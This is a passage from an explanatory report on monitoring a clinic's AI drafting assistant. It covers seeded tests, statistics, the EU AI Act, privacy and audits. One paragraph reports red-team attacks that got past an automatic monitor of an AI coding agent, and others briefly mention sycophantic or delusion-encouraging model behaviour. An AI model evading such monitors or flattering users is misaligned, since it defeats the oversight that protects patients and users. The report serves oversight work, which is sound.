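M₀ is performance at the baseline, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the largest drop that the users can accept. Dolin and colleagues write about models that predict or diagnose rather than chatbots, but the same test works for nurses. If the nurses caught 132 of 150 seeded drafts in the first three months, the baseline is 88%. A τ of eight points then puts the lowest acceptable rate at 80%, the claimed minimum.

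The baseline should stay fixed, because if the clinics compared each month only with the previous one, the catch rate could fall by a point a month for two years without setting off an alarm. They should also look at each site separately. With six sites of equal size, an overall rate of 90% could mean 96% at five of them and 60% at the sixth.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the clinics run it every month, the chance of at least one in a year is

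1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

With four independent indicators it is 91%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports an extreme case in simulation, where a monitoring system that renewed its certificate 100 times, allowing a 5% error each time, had a 99% probability of a false alarm or a failed certificate. In another simulation, setting the tolerable change after seeing the outcome tripled the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to 15%.

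The clinics could make each test stricter, but they would then notice real problems later. Statisticians have also developed methods that stay valid no matter how often someone checks the data or when they stop. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) suggests using these methods to monitor AI. The betting test for complaints about a group is one of them.

For a small organisation, a quick second test is simpler. Nurses who catch 90% have about an 11% chance of setting off the clinics' alarm at least once in a year, but only about a 0.1% chance a year of failing both a monthly test and the repeat. Nurses who catch 70% fail both about 85% of the time, so the clinics lose little by confirming the result before acting drastically. The clinics should not wait for confirmation when a real patient has received a dangerous reply.

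### Which evidence survives an update

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) limits its results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the environment. But discarding all earlier evidence after each update would leave a frequently updated product with almost none. The clinics can instead check whether the update changed anything that each finding depends on.

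| Evidence | After a new model | After a new review screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of drafts that are dangerous | Expired | Still valid |
| Share that nurses catch | Doubtful | Expired |
| Reasons why busy nurses skip checks | Mostly still valid | Needs another look |
| Collection of past dangerous drafts | Useful for testing, but the old scores no longer apply | Useful for testing |

The catch rate measured with the old model may not hold for a new one, even though a doctor writes the seeded drafts. The new model may make less obvious mistakes, and its better everyday drafts may make nurses less watchful. Zhao and colleagues expect people who supervise self-driving cars to become less watchful too as the cars improve. If an update halved the dangerous drafts from 20 a month to ten but nurses' catch rate fell from 88% to 65%, the number reaching patients would rise from 2.4 to 3.5 a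 month.

A threshold can also fail after the model it was based on is replaced. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, a smaller model replaced a larger one, and the miss rate rose to 16% under a threshold based on the old model's scores, against a target of 10%. A threshold based on fresh data from the new model kept the miss rate at 9.9%.

Statisticians can give old evidence partial credit. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. This shows how little old evidence can count in a new setting, but the clinics can't use the same ratio because it depends on the example's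 assumptions and the car's software stays the same.

A little doubt about an update can greatly increase the test driving needed to support a safety claim. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The company then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and it needs no more. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did, because she had strong independent reasons to trust the original and knows only that the new version is probably no worse.

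Zhao and colleagues point out that a product can improve on average even though some updates make it worse, so a series of good updates doesn't show that the latest one is good too. The clinics should therefore ask the supplier for advance notice of updates and run each new model alongside the old one, with its output hidden, before switching.

### Turning findings into new tests

The two replies that confused a mother and daughter should lead to a test that every later version has to pass. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the UK public sector, recommends using incidents and feedback to update the tests, and retesting after any change to the data, model or surrounding software.

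Each incident needs more than one test case, because a supplier could fix the problem for the exact names in a single case and leave the underlying fault. The clinics could write 60 variations with different relatives, surnames and medicines, give the supplier 30 and keep the rest secret. If the new version passes the 30 the supplier saw but fails many of the others, the repair was too narrow.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did something similar for Anthropic's automatic check of Claude Code's actions. It found attacks that got past the check and shared some of them with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Rerunning only the earlier failures would not have revealed the new ones,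 so the clinics should also rerun cases that the assistant used to handle well.

These tests prevent known problems from returning unnoticed. The clinics chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so the tests can't measure how common problems are in use.

### How much a clean record is worth

Critics object that monitoring can create false confidence. Managers may take a year without a serious incident as proof of safety and cut the pharmacist's hours. Decades of safety engineering research largely supports this objection.

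Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer can infer from a period t₀ without failure if she knows nothing else about the system and its failure rate is constant. The chance of no failure in a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Suppose the clinics have had six months without a serious harm. The chance of another month without one is 6/7, or 86%. For the next six months it is 50%, and for the next five years 9%. A record can therefore support a prediction about a period much shorter than its own, but it is weak evidence about a longer one.

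A supplier's reputation has similar limits. If ten previous updates were all safe and the clinics know nothing else, the same kind of calculation gives an 11/12 chance that the next one is safe. The remaining 1/12 chance that it is unsafe is too high for the clinics to skip testing.

These formulas assume that someone would have noticed a failure and that conditions stay the same. The clinics may have no incidents on record because patients went to hospital without telling them, or because the record covers a quiet summer. Salako and Muhammad show that when failures can cluster, more failure-free data can eventually *reduce* justified confidence. A long run of successes may just mean that conditions have been easy, and it is weak evidence of how the system performs in hard ones.

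*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start a new record. The log also has to record what kind of failure it was. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, restoring confidence after one failure took about 1,000 times as many further successes when the analysis distinguished missed dangers from false alarms as when it lumped them together. If the kind is unknown, they recommend working through every possibility and using the least favourable result.

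The objection is weaker when a clean record is only part of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a death would support 95% confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. A standard calculation that ignores other evidence gives 275 million miles. If assessors are 90% confident, from tests and a simple backup system, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, the number falls to 69 million. If they are 10% confident, it rises to 476 million. Good evidence from before release therefore makes evidence from use more informative, but only if the initial confidence is justified.

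In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini argue that no single numerical limit applies to all software. The level of dependability people can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and what they know about similar systems. An assistant that must give fewer than one dangerous reply in 1,000 is much easier to assess than an aircraft control system that may fail only once in a billion hours.

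Organisations can also make smaller claims and extend them gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. On the first day, regulators need only enough evidence to cover the first six months and the few aircraft flying then, not the type's whole service life. If those flights are safe, they provide evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

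The clinics could expand in the same way, from three nurses to one site and then to all six. But if each stage were as large as all the earlier ones combined and the clinics had no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give them only an even chance of getting through each stage without a failure. The clinics therefore need good test results before the first stage and a working review at every stage, and the pharmacist should keep her hours.

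## Legal duties, privacy and outside access

The clinics have tested their nurses to find out whether the drafting assistant is safe. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will soon require part of that work for some AI systems. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Some duties fall on the provider, which sells the system under its own name, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If the clinics were in the EU, their supplier would be the provider and they would be the deployer.

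### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one harmonised standard, on quality management. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the main new duties in August 2026 concerned transparency, including informing users and marking AI-generated content.

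Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for years. A system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier that installs a new model every few months would lose the exemption if that counts as a significant change.

The drafting assistant might not be high-risk. It would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment. But under the amended rules, software meant only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component, and a supplier could well describe a drafting tool that way.

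| Duty | Who has it | System or users? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system, except in remote biometric identification |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Users, who must be able to oversee the system effectively |
| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Provider | The system |
| Assigning overseers, monitoring and keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Both |
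| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Provider | Mainly the system |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Harm linked to the system |

A high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists the required log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, a log of inputs, outputs and errors might be enough, even without a record of what users did.

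*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a bare log is inadequate when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes that logs also record who had authority at each point, where someone checked the work and who made the final decision. These fields would make the logs much better evidence, but it is hard to read Article 12 as requiring them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) more cautiously accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that it can still fail to support a finding that effective oversight was possible.

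Article 14 is the duty most directly about users. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it as saying that overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. The provider can build in measures for this, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Nurses might still miss 35% of dangerous drafts even if the supplier gave them a clear warning about over-reliance and a button for rejecting drafts.

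As deployers, the clinics would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they would also have to monitor the system and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. If they had reason to think that using the system as instructed might endanger patients, they would have to suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. October's catch rate of 65% might well give them such a reason. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and documenting her authority, when she should intervene, and what happens when the system misbehaves. A seeded test measures how often she succeeds, which those documents leave out.

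The supplier's own monitoring must cover the system's performance throughout its life, using data that deployers "may" provide. The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires enough data to evaluate continuing compliance with the design requirements. These include effective oversight, so the supplier has a good reason to collect evidence about nurses as well as drafts. The Commission's template for monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027, should clarify how much evidence the supplier needs.

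Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone dies, and within two days if it is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights this way, since device law already covers injuries. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30* by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance would require a deployer to take over the reporting if the provider did not answer within 24 hours.

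An incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm. If a nurse stops a draft that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner, nobody has to report it, although a report would be just as useful for preventing the next mistake. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026, but the duty covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027 at the earliest, so there is probably nothing to report under it yet.

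### The United States and Britain

Neither country has a general law like the AI Act, but both already require medical device manufacturers to report serious harm, whether or not the device contains AI.

| Rules | Serious injury | Death | Most urgent cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great Britain, since June 2025 | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days, for a serious threat to public health |
| United States | 30 days | 30 days | 5 working days, when urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm |

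The British rules also require manufacturers to plan and carry out monitoring of devices in use. US rules rely more on reports, though the Food and Drug Administration can order studies of some devices after release.

US law does not treat some decision-support software as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. This resembles the clinics' assumption that "a nurse checks every reply" and has the same weakness, because a professional who can review a recommendation may not do it. A tool that qualifies could therefore be exempt from the reporting rules that might reveal careless review.

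Rao and colleagues cite a White House memorandum that requires federal agencies to monitor AI continuously. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The same article gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls, so the auditors could be in place a month before the standards. What the audits reveal will depend largely on what the auditors can see. An auditor of internal controls could confirm that a company has a procedure for helping suicidal users without learning how often it works.

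Britain has tried to encourage a market for independent checks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued the country's AI assurance industry at £1.01 billion in 2024, and its roadmap projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. The Starmer government published the roadmap in September 2025 and has since left office. The roadmap describes third parties as especially useful to firms that can't verify a system themselves, but it is a policy paper and gives auditors no legal right to see a firm's records. The financial regulator's AI Live Testing is also voluntary.

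The clinics could therefore use much the same assistant in all three places but have quite different duties. The rules described here would not specifically require a seeded test in any of them.

### The privacy conflict

The record of the ibuprofen reply shows that a particular patient has a sore knee and takes a blood thinner, and that nurse N07 spent 11 seconds on the message. The clinics needed these details to learn much from the mistake, but the same details let anyone who opens the log read about the patient's health and judge the nurse.

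Data protection law still applies to personal data that organisations handle under the AI Act (Article 2(7) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, proposed amendments to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) were still under negotiation this summer.

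Consent seems the obvious answer, but it can bias the evidence. Suppose 30% of patients refuse to let the clinics study their messages, many of them because they have HIV or a psychiatric illness. Their medicines are more likely to interact with others, so 1.2 in 1,000 of the replies they receive are dangerous, compared with 0.4 in 1,000 for everyone else. The true rate is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.64 in 1,000

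The clinics would see only 0.4.

The GDPR allows legal grounds other than consent, and the clinics can often rely on one of these to check the safety of care. They would still have to tell patients about the checks and collect no more than they need. Using the same messages to train the supplier's next model is a different purpose, and patients should be able to refuse it without affecting their care. Consent is an even weaker basis for studying nurses, because employees can't easily refuse their employer.

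Retention involves a similar trade-off. If the clinics deleted messages after six months, a thief or a curious manager would have less to find. But when the clinics discovered in October that the assistant had confused a mother and daughter, they could have searched for similar cases only back to April. Keeping monthly totals for longer would let them track known problems, but not find problems nobody had thought to count. Anthropic faced a similar limit when it looked for a trend in disempowerment.

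Some customers, probably including hospitals, banks and law firms, forbid the developer to store anything, so the developer's data will over-represent people with less at stake. These customers can keep the logs themselves and send the developer only counts or carefully chosen examples. The AI Act may require them to keep the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers need to keep only the logs under their control, and the same limit applies to deployers. A customer whose contract keeps logs from the developer is therefore responsible for any logs it holds.

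Children need more protection, but removing them from the data can hide harm to them. If the supplier receives no messages about patients under 16, it can't find out whether the assistant miscalculates their weight-based doses. The clinics could have their own paediatric nurse read these messages and report only the errors to the supplier. The developer of a public chatbot has a harder problem, because it may not know which users are children, and checking everyone's age means collecting more personal data from adults too.

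### Oversight logs as staff surveillance

A log that shows whether nurses supervise an AI assistant also shows how quickly each nurse works. *Agentic process evidence* describes a security standard by the non-profit OWASP under which logs of certain critical actions include the approver's identity. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose log identifies only the customer organisation, not the individual overseer. Recording individual overseers would mean rebuilding parts of the system and might conflict with privacy.

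Employers will be tempted to use such records to judge staff. Article 26 requires them to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't forbid using the log to discipline those workers. Employment and data protection law may limit that. Annex III also lists AI that evaluates workers, so if the supplier added a feature that scored nurses from their clicks, that feature would probably be high-risk even if the drafting assistant were not.

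Judging individual nurses by their seeded test results over short periods would be unfair. Suppose ten nurses each receive five of the 50 seeded drafts a month, and the manager warns anyone who misses two or more. A nurse who catches 90% of dangerous drafts has an 8% chance of a warning each month and a 64% chance of at least one in a year. A nurse who catches only 70% has a 53% chance of avoiding a warning each month.

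A full year gives about 60 drafts per nurse, enough to distinguish these two fairly well. The clinics also have a duty to patients if one nurse keeps missing dangerous drafts. They could replace names with codes and give the key only to a clinical trainer who has no say over pay or promotion. The trainer would contact a nurse whose results stayed poor over many drafts. Management and staff should agree beforehand on the few cases that would go beyond the trainer, such as deliberate falsification. Otherwise, nurses may protect themselves by opening the medication list for every draft without reading it, which would make the log useless as evidence.

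### What privacy safeguards cost in evidence

| Safeguard | What it protects | Cost in evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codes instead of names | Patients' and nurses' identities | Small, if a trusted person holds the key |
| No message text | What patients wrote | Nobody can judge whether an approved draft was dangerous |
| Early deletion | Old records, from theft and new uses | Slow changes and newly discovered problems are harder to study |
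| A right to opt out | Patients' control over their data | The people at greatest risk may be missing |
| Published summaries only | Individual conversations | Rare problems may disappear, as with Clio and Urania |
| Reading records only on site | Records, from copying | Other researchers can't easily repeat the analysis |

The clinics would usually lose less evidence by limiting who can read the records than by limiting what the records contain. With codes and on-site reading, a doctor could still check the ibuprofen draft, which would be impossible with a log that left out the text. Restricting access is less protective than never collecting the text, because a breach could expose all of it. If the clinics can't secure the messages, they should keep less and accept weaker claims.

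### Who can see what

The evidence about one reply is usually spread across several organisations.

| | Conversations or drafts | Users' decisions | Outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Often, unless the customer forbids storage | Seldom | Hardly ever |
| Supplier of the assistant | Usually | Usually | Seldom |
| Clinics | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Outside auditor | Only with permission or legal powers | Only with permission or legal powers | Only with permission or legal powers |

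The developer could find an unusual error among millions of conversations without knowing whether a patient took the advice. The clinics might know that she went to hospital, but not that the same error had occurred at 40 other organisations. An auditor would need access to both the developer and the clinics to connect these facts. Diakopoulos (2026) also notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit may need access to several parties, because organisations often build applications on another developer's model.

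According to Diakopoulos, an auditor must at least be able to give a model inputs and observe its outputs. Deeper access can include the model's parameters, source code and training data, and helps auditors test, for example, whether someone could remove the model's safeguards. An auditor with every parameter would still need records of use, or permission to run a seeded test, to learn how many dangerous drafts nurses catch.

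### Four ways to give outsiders evidence

| Remedy | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audited access | Whether the original records support a claim | Someone has to grant or compel access |
| Donated data | What happened in whole conversations | Volunteers may be unusual and may delete embarrassing chats |
| Shared summaries | Broad patterns across many users | The company usually chooses the categories |
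| Reports to regulators | Serious incidents at many organisations | They leave out unnoticed harm and most near misses |

Researchers can collect donated data without the company's cooperation. Diakopoulos considers data from real people's experience stronger evidence than data from simulated users. The developers who shared their coding sessions with Baumann and colleagues let outsiders see human corrections that they would not otherwise have seen. But a donor can consent only for herself, and a patient's chat may also describe her daughter's illness or her husband's drinking. Researchers should remove such details before anyone else reads the data.

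Regulators can interpret the reports they receive more easily when they know how often people use the system. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should connect information about where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and impacts follow. With that information, a regulator could tell whether 12 incidents came from 600 replies or six million. Rao and colleagues found that poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents hampers all kinds of monitoring. However, joining datasets makes it easier to identify people, so governments should connect totals rather than individual records wherever totals are enough.

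The EU now has the strongest powers over audited access of the three jurisdictions described here. Its AI Office can order access to certain AI systems, make companies retain data, inspect premises, and appoint independent experts and auditors. These powers cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. They generally exclude medical devices, and national authorities still supervise hospitals and clinics that only use a system. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so its access won't automatically help academic researchers.

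The remedies work better together. Suppose the supplier claims that it records every incident its customers report. An auditor collects 60 reported incidents directly from clinics and looks for each in the supplier's records. If the supplier had lost or left out 5% of all incidents, the chance that all 60 would be there is

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

A complete match would be fairly strong evidence that fewer than 5% are missing, if the 60 are a random sample and the supplier doesn't know which ones the auditor has. It would not provide evidence about incidents that nobody noticed.

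### Whether to trust company-run evidence

Companies often have the only data. Outsiders could not have estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, or sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of disempowerment. Companies have also published findings that embarrass them. OpenAI described how it overruled its testers' doubts about the sycophantic update, and Anthropic reported that its model had encouraged delusions. When companies publish in detail, outsiders can also find weaknesses in the work, such as the possible false positives in Anthropic's figure for severe reality distortion.

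Sceptics reply that readers see only what a company chooses to release. OpenAI did not give error rates for its distress detectors, and Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions did not report how many of all sessions were harmful. Some disclosures, such as those about the sycophantic update and the decline in Claude Code, came only after users had complained loudly, so they are poor evidence that companies volunteer problems the public hasn't noticed. Diakopoulos warns that conflicts of interest can compromise an audit. He suggests calling a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise rather than an audit.

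The sceptics are right to distrust favourable comparisons, especially when a company uses them to justify a product it wants to sell. They are less persuasive about findings that damage the company, which it has little reason to invent but may still understate. Some findings that look unflattering also serve the company. For example, the low catch rate among Anthropic's human testers helped to justify its automatic check.

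An outside auditor could settle many of these doubts without publishing anyone's conversations. The auditor would fix the definitions before seeing the results, draw a random sample of both flagged and unflagged records, have people label them on the company's premises, and publish the totals and error rates. The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors could give those auditors this authority. But the companies would still choose and pay their own auditors, a conflict of interest that regulators can avoid by appointing the auditors themselves.
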